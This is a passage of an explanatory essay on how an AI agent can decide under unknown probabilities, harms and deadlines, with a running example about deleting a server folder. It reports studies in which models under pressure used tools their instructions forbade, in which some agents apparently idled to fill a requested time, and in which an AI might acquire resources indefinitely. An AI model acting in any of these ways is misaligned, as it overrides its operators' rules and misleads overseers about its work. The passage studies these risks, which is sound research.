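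Most of these rules also require the agent to put numbers on its payoffs. These numbers usually come from choices between lotteries, and Maskin finds it a bit odd to rely on lotteries in a theory that rejects probabilities, so he also considers agents that can only rank outcomes. This suits the server agent, which may know that losing research data is worse than a short outage, but not how much worse.

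For such agents, Maskin drops the condition about duplicate states and requires that an option beat another if it is never worse and sometimes better. He also requires that adding states in which all the options do equally well make no difference. Together with his remaining conditions, these requirements leave only two rules. Lexicographic maximin compares the worst outcomes, then the second-worst if those are tied, and so on. Lexicographic maximax starts from the best outcomes instead.

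In the server table, the agent does nothing under the cautious rule and deletes immediately under the optimistic one. As long as checking has some drawback, neither rule would lead it to check first, even with different numbers, because a check can turn out worse than doing nothing and its best result is worse than the best result of deleting immediately.

### When the probabilities disagree

An agent that can't settle on one probability may still be able to rule some out. It can then treat one option as better than another only if that option has a higher expected payoff under every remaining probability.

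Suppose the disk is as likely to be about to fill up as not, whether or not anyone needs the folder. The agent can say only that the chance p that someone needs the folder is between 0.2 and 0.7. The expected payoffs at the two ends of that range are:

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 44 | −21 |
| Check first | 12 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Checking beats doing nothing throughout the range, so the agent can reject doing nothing without knowing p. But deleting beats checking only if p is below about 0.49. The range includes probabilities above and below that, so neither deleting nor checking is better across the whole range.

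Checking and deleting are not equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Making the check free would raise its payoffs to 16 and 6, but it would still beat deleting at only some of the probabilities in the range. The agent therefore cannot weigh risk against delay here. There may be no correct figure between 0.2 and 0.7 for it to find by thinking harder, because its evidence may not support a narrower range.

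New evidence can resolve the disagreement. If reading a few files narrows the range of probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.4, deleting is better under every remaining probability. Otherwise the agent needs a further rule. Under a well-known rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, the agent picks the option with the best worst-case expected payoff. Here that option is checking, with a worst case of 2, compared with −21 for deleting and 0 for doing nothing. If the set contained every possible probability, this rule would be ordinary maximin. The agent could also take a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected payoffs, as in Hurwicz's rule, and would then delete if the weight on the best was above about 0.42. This makes the ranking complete again, but the ranking depends on a weight that does not come from the evidence.

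### Outcomes the agent has not thought of

Every rule so far assumes that the agent can say what might happen. Suppose a synchronisation program on the server treats a missing folder as an instruction to delete all other copies. An agent that has never considered this has no column for it in the table. Philosophers call this unawareness, and it is harder to handle than missing probabilities.

The agent could add a column headed "something else", but it would not know what payoffs to enter. Maximin requires a worst payoff for each option, and the worst may be something the agent has never imagined. Even doing nothing, which leaves the folder in place, could have consequences the agent hasn't thought of. Arrow and Hurwicz do not assume a fixed list of states, but their result still relies on the best and worst payoffs. A set of probabilities doesn't help either unless the agent can put some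 limit on the value of the outcomes it has missed.

How much the "something else" column matters depends on how familiar the task is. People have emptied standard temporary folders many times, they understand well what happens, and the surprises have mostly been small, so an agent can reasonably treat the column as unimportant there. It has less reason to do so on a hospital's custom-built control system, where it doesn't know how the parts interact and has no record of similar deletions. Success on ordinary servers is weak evidence about that system, because the danger may come from a mechanism that ordinary servers don't have.

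Unawareness also limits what the agent can learn by checking on its own, since it will look only for problems it has thought of. If it asks the folder's owner, the owner may mention the synchronisation program, which the agent would not have known to ask about.

### Whether ignorance makes waiting better

Research on optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to end a process, shows that not knowing the probabilities can shorten the time an agent should wait before doing something irreversible. When the probabilities are known, waiting is valuable because the agent may learn something before it commits.

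*A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* (Alvarez and Christensen, 2019) considers a planner who has several candidate probability models and prepares for the worst of them. The planner knows the payoff from stopping now, whichever model is right, but the value of waiting depends on future events and therefore on the model. Preparing for the worst model can only lower the value of waiting, so the planner never stops later than someone who trusts a single model from the set, and may stop sooner. Alvarez and Christensen's *A Class of Solvable Multidimensional Stopping Problems*, published the same year, also shows that enlarging the set of models never makes the planner more willing to wait.

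In the two-dimensional problem, the worst case also affects the rate at which the planner discounts later payoffs, so the planner can be pessimistic about the timescale as well as about how the payoffs will grow.

Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, found both effects in a model of a coal-fired power plant. The owner can run the plant for up to 30 years or close it at any time and recover 30% of the original investment. The plant's future earnings depend on climate policy. The owner would run it for the full 30 years if they knew current policies would continue, but would close it immediately if they knew strict policies with a high carbon price were coming.

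When the owner had to infer the policy from noisy emissions data, it closed between the second and eighth years under the strictest policies, though it should have closed at once. Mazzon and Tankov then assumed that the owner was also unsure of the probabilities of the policies and disliked that uncertainty. Such an owner gave more weight to the worst scenario and tended to close earlier. This model still starts from a reference set of probabilities, so it does not describe an owner who has none.

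Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, study a planner who ranks plans by a mix of their worst and best expected payoffs. In their example about when to carry out an investment project, planners who disliked ambiguity more were more eager to stop. They note that a plan chosen under this rule may no longer look best later. A server agent using the rule might begin an hour-long check and abandon it halfway. They therefore look for plans that the planner will still want to follow at every later stage.

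In these models, the planner knows the payoff from stopping now but is unsure about the future. The server agent is in that position if it knows that nobody needs the folder but doesn't know when the disk will fill up. Suppose deleting the folder now is worth 40 points. If the agent waits until tomorrow, the administrator will have approved a larger clean-up worth 60 points, but the agent gets nothing if the disk fills up overnight. An agent that is confident the chance of this is 10% values waiting at 54 points, so it waits. An agent that thinks the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and plans for the worst case, values waiting at 30 points, so it deletes the folder now.

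The effect reverses if the agent knows it has time but doesn't know whether anyone needs the files. With the "not urgent" payoffs from the first table, an agent that trusts an estimate of a 5% chance that someone needs them deletes at once, since deleting is worth 35 points and checking 34. An agent that thinks the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50% compares the worst cases, which are −10 for deleting and 16 for checking, so it checks. Worst-case planning pushes the agent away from the option whose results it knows least about, whether that is acting or waiting.

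When the agent is unsure about the harm and the timescale, it may neither delete the files nor check first. Suppose the chance that someone needs the files is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the chance that the disk is about to fill up is, independently, between 0.1 and 0.9. The worst expected payoffs are then about −28 for deleting, −3 for checking and 0 for doing nothing. Doing nothing has the best worst case, so the agent leaves the folder alone even if the disk is about to fill up.

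## Acting when the available time is unknown

An agent can sometimes act well with no idea of how long a situation will last. The standard example is the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for B dollars, where B is a whole number, and does not know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew the season's length would rent throughout if it were shorter than B days and otherwise buy on the first day. The lowest possible cost for a season of T days is therefore T or B dollars, whichever is smaller.

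The skier can stay close to that cost by renting for B − 1 days and buying on day B. If the season ends before day B, the skier has only rented, which was the best choice. Otherwise, the skier pays (B − 1) + B, when buying on the first day would have cost B. The total is never more than 2 − 1/B times the lowest possible cost. If skis cost $10, the skier pays $19 in the worst case, when $10 would have been enough.

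No other fixed buying day has a better guarantee. If a skier buys on day 5 and the season ends that evening, they have paid $14 when renting would have cost $5. A skier who buys later than day 10 can pay at least $20 when $10 would have been enough.

Choosing the buying day at random improves the guarantee, as long as the length of the season does not depend on the choice. The best probabilities are proportional to (1 − 1/B)^(B − i) for day i, up to day B, so later days are more likely. If skis cost $2, the skier buys on the first day with probability 1/3 and on the second with probability 2/3. The average cost is $1.33 in a one-day season, where the lowest possible cost is $1, and $2.67 in a longer season, where the lowest is $2. Both averages are 1.33 times the lowest possible cost, compared with 1.5 times for the fixed rule. As B grows, this factor rises toward e/(e − 1), or about 1.58,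 and the fixed rule's factor rises toward 2.

The server agent can face the same problem. Suppose the administrator is on leave and will bring a larger disk when they return. Until then, the agent can keep the folder by renting overflow storage for $5 a day, or delete it and lose data that would cost $500 to recreate. Here B, the ratio of harm to delay cost (H/c), is 100 days. If the agent rents for 99 days and deletes the folder on the 100th, the company pays less than twice the lowest possible cost, no matter when the administrator returns.

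This guarantee treats the lost data as an ordinary expense. It allows the agent to delete the folder the day before the new disk arrives. If the company could not recover from the loss, B would be so large that following the rule would amount to waiting.

### When the price is unknown too

The guarantee disappears if the skier knows neither the length of the season nor the price of skis, and learns the price only on buying them. Any rule, including a random one, falls into one of two cases:

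- The skier never buys. The skis might have cost $1 and the season might last T days, so the skier pays T times the best cost, and T can be as large as one likes.
- The skier has some chance q, above zero, of buying by some day k. The season might end on day k, so that renting would have cost k dollars. The skier pays at least q·B on average, which is q·B/k times the cost of renting, and B can be as large as one likes.

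Every rule can therefore turn out arbitrarily bad. Knowing either quantity puts a limit on the skier's regret:

| What the skier knows | Rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Price B | Rent for B − 1 days, then buy | B − 1 dollars |
| Length T | Rent throughout | Less than T dollars |
| Neither | Any rule | No limit |

Knowing the price of skis is more useful than knowing the length of the season. A skier who knows the price can keep the total below twice the lowest possible cost, while one who knows only that the season lasts 30 days can be sure that renting will cost at most 30 times the lowest possible cost, provided that skis cost at least a day's rent. Still, the limit on regret can be enough for the server agent. If it knows that the administrator will return in three days and that storage costs $5 a day, it can keep the folder for at most $15 without knowing what the files are worth.

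A rough idea of the price also restores a guarantee. If B is between L and U, the skier should buy after about √(L·U) days, and will pay at most about 1 + √(U/L) times the lowest possible cost. Suppose the server agent knows only that H/c is between 10 and 1,000 days. Deleting the folder after 100 days keeps its total loss within 11 times the lowest possible. This result is much weaker than the one for checking time, where a thousandfold uncertainty about the harm added only about $12. A little more checking removed most of the danger in that case, whereas the agent here must eventually accept either the full harm or unlimited delay.

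### The discount factor as a chance of survival

The ski-rental rule needs no assumption about the length of the season, but reinforcement learning usually makes a strong assumption about how long the agent will run. It does this through the discount factor γ, treated as the agent's chance of surviving each step. With γ at 0.99, half of all runs end within 69 steps, and about 37% last longer than the average of 100. Because the chance of surviving is the same at every step, an agent that has already run for 500 steps still expects another 100.

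A designer who is unsure of the hazard rate, meaning the chance of stopping per unit of time, should not simply use the average rate. The 1/(1 + kt) discount that Fedus and colleagues use in this case comes from Peter Sozou's 1998 paper, *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*. Sozou averaged the chance of surviving until time t, e^(−ht), over an exponential distribution of hazard rates h with mean k:

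∫ e^(−ht)·(1/k)·e^(−h/k) dh = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. With k at 0.1, the two discounts are:

| Delay (t) | Hazard rate known to be 0.1: e^(−kt) | Hazard rate uncertain, mean 0.1: 1/(1 + kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.091 |

At a delay of 100, the uncertain agent gives a reward about 2,000 times as much weight, because an agent that survives for long was probably in a safe situation from the start. If it survives 100 units of time, its average estimate of the hazard rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.009.

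This can change which of two rewards the agent prefers. Suppose the server agent can free 100 gigabytes now or 150 gigabytes ten steps from now. With an uncertain hazard rate, the later option is worth 75, so the agent takes the 100. If both options are 100 steps further away, they are worth 9.1 and 12.5, and the agent plans to wait for the larger one. It will keep to this plan if it learns from having survived, but if it resets its estimate of the hazard rate to a mean of 0.1 when the time comes, it will switch to the smaller one.

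The exponential prior also makes the agent's expected running time infinite, because it gives enough weight to hazard rates very close to zero. If the rate were known to be 0.1, the agent would expect to run for ten steps. Under the prior, an agent that earned one point per step would accept any finite loss of points to start. This resembles the problem of infinite expected harm, and the remedy is similar. Someone has to set a minimum hazard rate. With a minimum of 0.001, the expected run is at most 1,000 steps, but an agent that does not know the timescale has no basis for choosing 0.001 over 0.00001.

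### How the horizon changes risk-taking

The time an agent has left affects how much risk it takes as well as how long it waits. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose budget rises with its gains and falls with its losses. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero, and losses beyond that point don't affect it. This limited liability encourages the agent to gamble, while the prospect of future rewards encourages it to keep its budget from running out.

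In their main example, an AI assistant's budget is the patience of the person using it. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one:

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average as the agent counts it, with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
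| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

In the last column, the agent can lose no more than its remaining 10 points, so it picks the answer that may make the person lose 100. If it has the same small budget but many rounds ahead, it asks for more detail, because losing the person's patience would end its future rewards. With a large budget, it gives the moderate answer, which has the best average.

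Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would not change the agent's choice, since it already ignores everything beyond the first 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer should instead reward an action that cannot lead to that outcome, if one exists. Similarly, a large penalty for lost data has no effect on a server agent whose run ends at noon if nobody notices the loss until three o'clock.

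The same researchers tried a small version of the problem on language models. A player starts with $1. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the money runs out. Working backwards from the last round gives the player's expected final wealth under the best play after each first choice:

| First choice | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
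|---|---|---|
| Gold | $6.88 | $10 |
| Silver | $6.50 | $11 |

Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, chose gold with three rounds to play and silver with ten. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver both times. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly. The researchers present this as a qualitative illustration. Gemini's change of choice is weak evidence that it understood the effect of the number of rounds, because it reached the right answer in the ten-round game by a wrong calculation. It counted the full $10 loss even when it had only $1, though it had correctly limited the loss in the three-round game.

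Deadlines also affect when an agent looks for a safer method. Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, model someone who must solve a problem by a known deadline. The person can work on a first idea, which may never work, or look for an alternative, which takes further work once found. Each hour without success is evidence against the first idea. If the person starts out 60% confident in an idea that would take an hour on average if it worked, their confidence falls to about 36% after an hour without success.

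With no deadline, the person may try the first idea for a while, then look for an alternative and never go back. When there is a deadline and effort is costly, the best plan can be to try the first idea, look for an alternative, and then return to the first idea near the end. By then a new idea would come too late to use, so the first idea is the better bet even if it is doubtful. Carnehl and Schneider call this last phase a "Hail Mary", after the desperate final throw in American football.

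A tighter deadline can make people look for alternatives sooner. People with plenty of time are tempted to see whether their first idea succeeds quickly and to leave the search until later. An early search is more valuable when time is short, because an alternative found late is useless. A deadline therefore does not always make an agent more careless.

In this model, a failed attempt wastes only time and effort, so the last-minute gamble is harmless. But on a server, the first idea may be to delete the folder, and returning to it at the last minute could destroy the data. The plan also depends on knowing how much time remains. If an agent instead faces a constant chance of being cut off, its expected remaining time never shrinks, so it has no final phase in which to gamble.

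### Goals with an end

A deadline also limits how far ahead an agent has any reason to plan, which a modest, finite target can fail to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why with the example of an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are accurate. More checking would always raise its confidence slightly, so it would keep checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, indefinitely.

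In the formula for checking time, this agent's penalty for delay is zero, so no finite amount of checking is enough. A server agent told to free exactly 400 gigabytes could recount the free space forever. Telling it to finish as soon as possible would not solve the problem, because it could free the space quickly and then keep checking the result forever.

Telling the agent to have 400 gigabytes free at six o'clock solves the problem, provided that nothing after six affects its reward. Giving it other goals can also help, because recounting takes time away from them. A repeated task, such as freeing 400 gigabytes every week, can help too. If the agent took over other machines to recount this week's total, the administrator might shut it down, and it would lose far more reward in later weeks than it would gain from a slightly more certain count.

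*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed around a limit of this kind. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and an episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode.

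The agent receives all the reward for an episode before its actions can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would bring it no more reward, even if it could see exactly how to do so. This reasoning depends on the agent being right about where its reward comes from. An agent that wrongly thought later events could change its reward would have a motive to influence them, so Cohen and colleagues also restrict the models of the world that the agent considers and its starting probabilities. The design is theoretical because its calculations are far too large for any real computer.

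Such an agent has no reason to seek power after its episode ends, but it also has no reason to prevent damage after that point. This matters little if the agent is confined to a sealed room, but a server agent changes the world while its episode is still running, and the effects may appear days later. If its episode ends when the disk has free space, the lost measurements don't affect its reward. A short horizon protects people from an agent's long-term plans, but the designer then has to penalize the agent for lasting harm before the episode ends.

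### Whether language models can tell the time

A language model has no internal clock, so it can learn the time only from its context, such as a timestamp in a log or the output of a command. An agent may therefore misjudge how long a check will take, how long it has already worked, or whether its information is out of date.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks, including writing code and summarising text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the true durations. The models often gave times that would suit a person, such as minutes for a task that took them seconds.

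The models also had trouble judging which of two tasks would take longer. On 26 pairs that Garikaparthi chose to be difficult, their accuracy was between 46% and 58%, close to guessing. In 11 of these pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two of those 11 right. On six longer tasks that required tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

Newer agents do better in some respects. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks. They asked each agent to work for a set time, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate tests, they asked the agents to predict how long a task would take and to say afterward how long it had taken.

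| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in predictions | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error in recall, without time cues | 2.6 times | 5.4 times | 2.6 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. Astra kept close to the requested time, but its predictions of how long tasks would take were no better than Fable's, so keeping to a given time and knowing how much time a task needs are separate skills. An agent can also keep to the requested time without working for all of it. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up.

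Most of the predictions were too high, which matters when a deadline is near. If the disk will fill up in ten minutes and a check takes five, an agent that expects the check to take 15 may delete the folder unchecked, although it had enough time. Elapsed time is easier to estimate. With timestamps and other cues in view, Sol's recall was typically within 7%, so a designer can remove much of this ignorance by giving the agent a clock.

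An agent with a clock may still fail to take the time into account. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models look something up again when they should. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked up some information, such as a share price or a published rule, and a user then asked a question that depended on it. They varied the time between the lookup and the question, and asked people whether the agent should repeat the lookup.

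When the messages had no timestamps, agreement with people across 18 models was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With timestamps, it never exceeded 65%. Many models repeated more lookups, including ones that people thought unnecessary. Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

The server agent might therefore check in the morning that no program is using the folder and delete it in the afternoon without checking again. A general reminder to consider elapsed time hardly helped the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Detailed rules with examples helped a few of the stronger models, and further training on similar cases produced large gains in small open models. The failure thus seems to depend partly on training, and results for models from 2025 may not hold for those of late 2026.

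### What deadline pressure does to an agent's choices

An agent that correctly learns that delay does a lot of harm should check less. A deadline could also lead it to do something its instructions forbid. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. In each task, the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one for the same purpose. Its instructions prohibited the harmful tool and described the damage it would do, but the safe tool always returned an error.

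The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the stated consequences of delay grew. Other versions used financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of more power, or hints that nobody was watching.

Across 12 models and all six kinds of pressure, the average share of tasks in which the agent used the harmful tool rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% when the full series of messages was available. The differences between models were large:

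| Model | Without pressure | With up to 12 pressure messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

When the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models said no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the results.

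The averages combine six kinds of pressure, so they do not isolate the effect of a deadline, although Sehwag and colleagues report that every kind raised the use of harmful tools. The design also gives agents under pressure more opportunities to fail, because each new message allowed up to 12 more turns and a single use of the harmful tool at any point counted as a failure. Some agents might have used the harmful tool after the same number of failed attempts without any pressure. A comparison with equally long runs and neutral messages would show how much of the increase came from the pressure itself.

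The constant errors make the test harsher than most real work, but a server agent could face a similar situation. Suppose attempts to copy a folder to the backup drive keep failing while an automated alert counts down to a full disk. A shorter deadline is a good reason to skip a slow check that the administrator left to the agent's judgment. If the administrator has prohibited deletion without a backup, the agent should report the failure and stop, however little time remains.

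## Learning which actions are catastrophic, and asking for help

An agent that doesn't know how much harm an action would do could try it and see. Most reinforcement learning works this way, and it suits a program that can lose a game a thousand times while it learns to play. The server agent can't learn this way whether anyone needs the folder, because the test would destroy the files.

Suppose the agent might be on either of two servers. On one, the folder is a spare copy, and deleting it gains 100 points. On the other, it is the only copy, and deleting it loses H points. Every command short of deletion gives the same output on both servers, so the agent has the same chance, q, of ever deleting the folder on either. Compared with the best choice, it loses 100·(1 − q) points on average if the folder is a spare copy and q·H if it is the only copy. The agent minimizes the larger of these losses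 by setting q to 100/(100 + H), which makes them equal but requires it to know H. If H could be any size, every q above zero risks an unlimited loss, and with a q of zero the agent never frees any space.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Most learning theory avoids it by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some proofs assume a limit on how much one action can lose, some assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. The agent can then try everything, because its early losses become negligible when averaged over a long run.

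Another approach compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current position. Under this approach, an agent that has deleted a laboratory's only measurements counts as acting perfectly from that point on, since no policy could recover them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about the dangers of thorough exploration. It applies to an agent that is guaranteed to end up acting optimally, from wherever it then is, in any environment that follows computable probabilities. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because the best course may be one it hasn't tested. Unless it finds a way to earn almost the maximum reward forever, which could let it stop exploring, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or move beyond the agent's reach. On a server, this agent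 would eventually delete the measurements unless something, such as a change to its permissions, made that impossible. The theorem does not cover an agent that does well without being guaranteed to find the best policy.

Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted system that can choose actions for the agent. Their agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

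### What a limited number of questions can guarantee

A mentor is of little use if the agent has to ask about everything. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can stay safe while asking less and less often. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

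Multiplying payoffs across rounds penalizes small risks much more than averaging them does. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has an average of 0.999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only 37%.

The agent never sees its payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The researchers want regret to approach zero as T grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also approaches zero.

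For an answer to be useful more than once, it has to apply to similar situations. The paper calls this local generalization. If x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one, m the mentor's policy and μ the payoff, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. In other words, copying what the mentor did in a very similar situation is almost as safe as asking again.

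Even so, in general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the agent could be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

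The positive result requires the mentor to follow a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of actions is given by some policy in the class. Suppose the administrator deletes every folder that nobody has opened for some number of months, and the agent knows everything except the number. This class has a VC dimension of 1 because the rule can delete or keep any single folder, depending on the number, but can never delete the more recently opened of two folders and keep the other.

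If the VC dimension is finite and situations are not too concentrated in a few places, the agent can achieve both aims. A stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, removes the need for the condition about situations. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies and does the following:

- It asks the mentor in some randomly chosen rounds, and gives less weight to candidates that disagree with the answers.
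- In each round, it picks a candidate according to the weights and finds out which action that candidate proposes.
- It asks the mentor if the situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. Otherwise, it takes the action.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the danger of each mistake.

This agent can act without estimating H, or even L, because the mentor's choices already reflect what the files are worth. But it has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. An agent that measured similarity by name would treat an answer about a folder called "results_old" as an answer about "results_only", because the names differ by only a few letters.

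The guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent that deletes the measurements has no regret if the administrator would have deleted them too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where there is no mentor who almost always acts safely, it may be better not to use an agent at all.

### Earning reward, and managing without a mentor

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may never free any space, so the 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues adds a reward for doing the task. The agent gets a single run with no resets, some actions close off parts of the environment forever, and the number of possible situations may be infinite. The agent's regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same place. If the mentor reaches "Heaven" and the agent reaches "Hell", this regret keeps growing for the rest of the run.

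The researchers prove that the agent's average regret per round and the share of rounds in which it asks for help can both approach zero. They split the regret into two parts, how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in those situations. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every problem of the class keeps both parts small, so they could use such an algorithm unchanged.

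However, the need for questions falls very slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on the share of rounds with questions shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out the constant factors gives these shares:

| Rounds | One number per situation | Ten numbers per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.6% | 39% |

The paper describes these bounds as barely sublinear when n is large, and suggests that an agent could ask for help less often if it started with recorded examples. It also lists as a limitation the need to detect unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody yet knows how to do.

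The agent's threshold for asking about an unfamiliar situation also depends on T. In a longer run, small dangers have more time to add up, so the agent has to ask about situations that differ less from those it knows. An agent that doesn't know T can assume a short run and double its estimate each time the run exceeds it, which Plaut and colleagues mention as a standard technique. But this agent is least strict at the beginning, when a catastrophe would be just as permanent as it would be later.

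Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. In each round, the agent can either abstain, in which case it scores 0 and learns nothing, or follow an existing policy, in which case it scores at most 1 but could lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its results change gradually as situations become less familiar.

They prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no agent can learn safely, so it should always abstain. In less extreme cases, an agent can do well by acting only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and only where its evidence doesn't show that acting is harmful. Their guarantee requires situations to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

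This agent copes without a mentor because it can always abstain safely, losing only the reward it would have earned. But abstaining is no longer safe if the server's disk is about to fill up and halt the company's orders.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can also handle unknown dangers by being pessimistic about anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world might work. It selects models from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

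Suppose the server agent has four models of what deleting the folder would do:

| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing else happens | 70% |
| A program stops and restarts | 20% |
| Someone loses a day's work | 6% |
| A synchronisation program deletes every other copy | 4% |

The designer's choice of β determines which disasters the agent will ignore. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first three models, whose probabilities add up to 96%, and prepares for the loss of a day's work. At 0.97, it also considers the last model and prepares for the loss of every copy.

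To decide whether to hand over control, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero, the lowest possible value.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor, while the chance that it defers approaches zero. They also prove that for any event of limited complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause it unless the mentor has caused it first. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it, so this is an answer to the problem of outcomes missing from the agent's list.

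The guarantee covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor once deleted a folder that someone needed, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The calculation is also too large to do exactly in realistic environments.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large loss, −M, is also possible. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from a new method and much to lose. Suppose its current method is worth 0.9 and a new one would be worth 1 if it worked and −M if it didn't. The agent tries the new method only if it thinks the chance of failure is below 0.1/(1 + M). This threshold is 1% when M is 9, and 0.01% when M is 999.

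A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or lower. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it. In round t, a random takeover begins with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1 million.

Ebtekar and Cohen improve on the earlier result by proving how fast the agent catches up with the best of several mentors. They also prove a tighter safety bound, which no longer depends on how complex the environment is.

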